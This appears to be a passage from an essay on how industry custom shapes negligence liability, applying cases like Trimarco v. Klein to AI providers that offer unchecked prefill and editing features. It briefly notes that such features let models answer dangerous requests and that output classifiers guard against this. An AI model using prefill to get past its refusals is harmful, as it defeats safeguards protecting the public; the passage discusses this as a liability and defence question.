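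### How a common practice becomes evidence of care

A voluntary standard can acquire legal force without a new law, because juries in negligence cases may consider what other companies do. According to the American Law Institute's restatement of the law on physical harm, following a custom is evidence that a defendant was careful, and departing from it in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboat owners lost because their boats lacked radios, even though most of their competitors' boats lacked them too.

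*Trimarco v. Klein* (1982) shows the rule working against a company that falls behind common practice. A tenant in New York was badly cut when the ordinary glass door around his bath broke. Landlords had commonly used shatterproof glass in bathrooms for many years, but his landlord had never replaced the door. New York's highest court held that the jury could treat the landlord's failure to follow this practice as evidence of negligence. The practice didn't have to be universal, but the jury had to find it reasonable. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had heard other evidence that it shouldn't have.

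An old model that still accepts unchecked prefills could become the equivalent of that glass door, but it isn't yet, because providers and hosts still differ over prefill and a court would struggle to find a settled practice of removing it. A plaintiff would have a stronger argument that providers should use external classifiers. Several large providers already do, and a company can follow the rule "never offer prefill to the public without checking the output" without giving up the feature.

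Published tests would make an industry custom much easier to prove. An expert witness could point to a table showing that comparable services answered 6 dangerous requests in 100 while the defendant's answered 70. The defendant could argue that the other services were larger, or that its own customers were all vetted researchers. The second argument would be a good one, because custom means the practice of companies in similar circumstances, and a rule for public writing apps wouldn't automatically apply to a laboratory.

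A jury would compare the writing-app company with other apps, not with Anthropic. If most apps with an editing button keep the original reply, check the continuation and limit anonymous use, the company will find it hard to explain why it does none of this. If most apps do nothing, the company can point that out, and the stranger will have to persuade the jury that the whole industry was careless.
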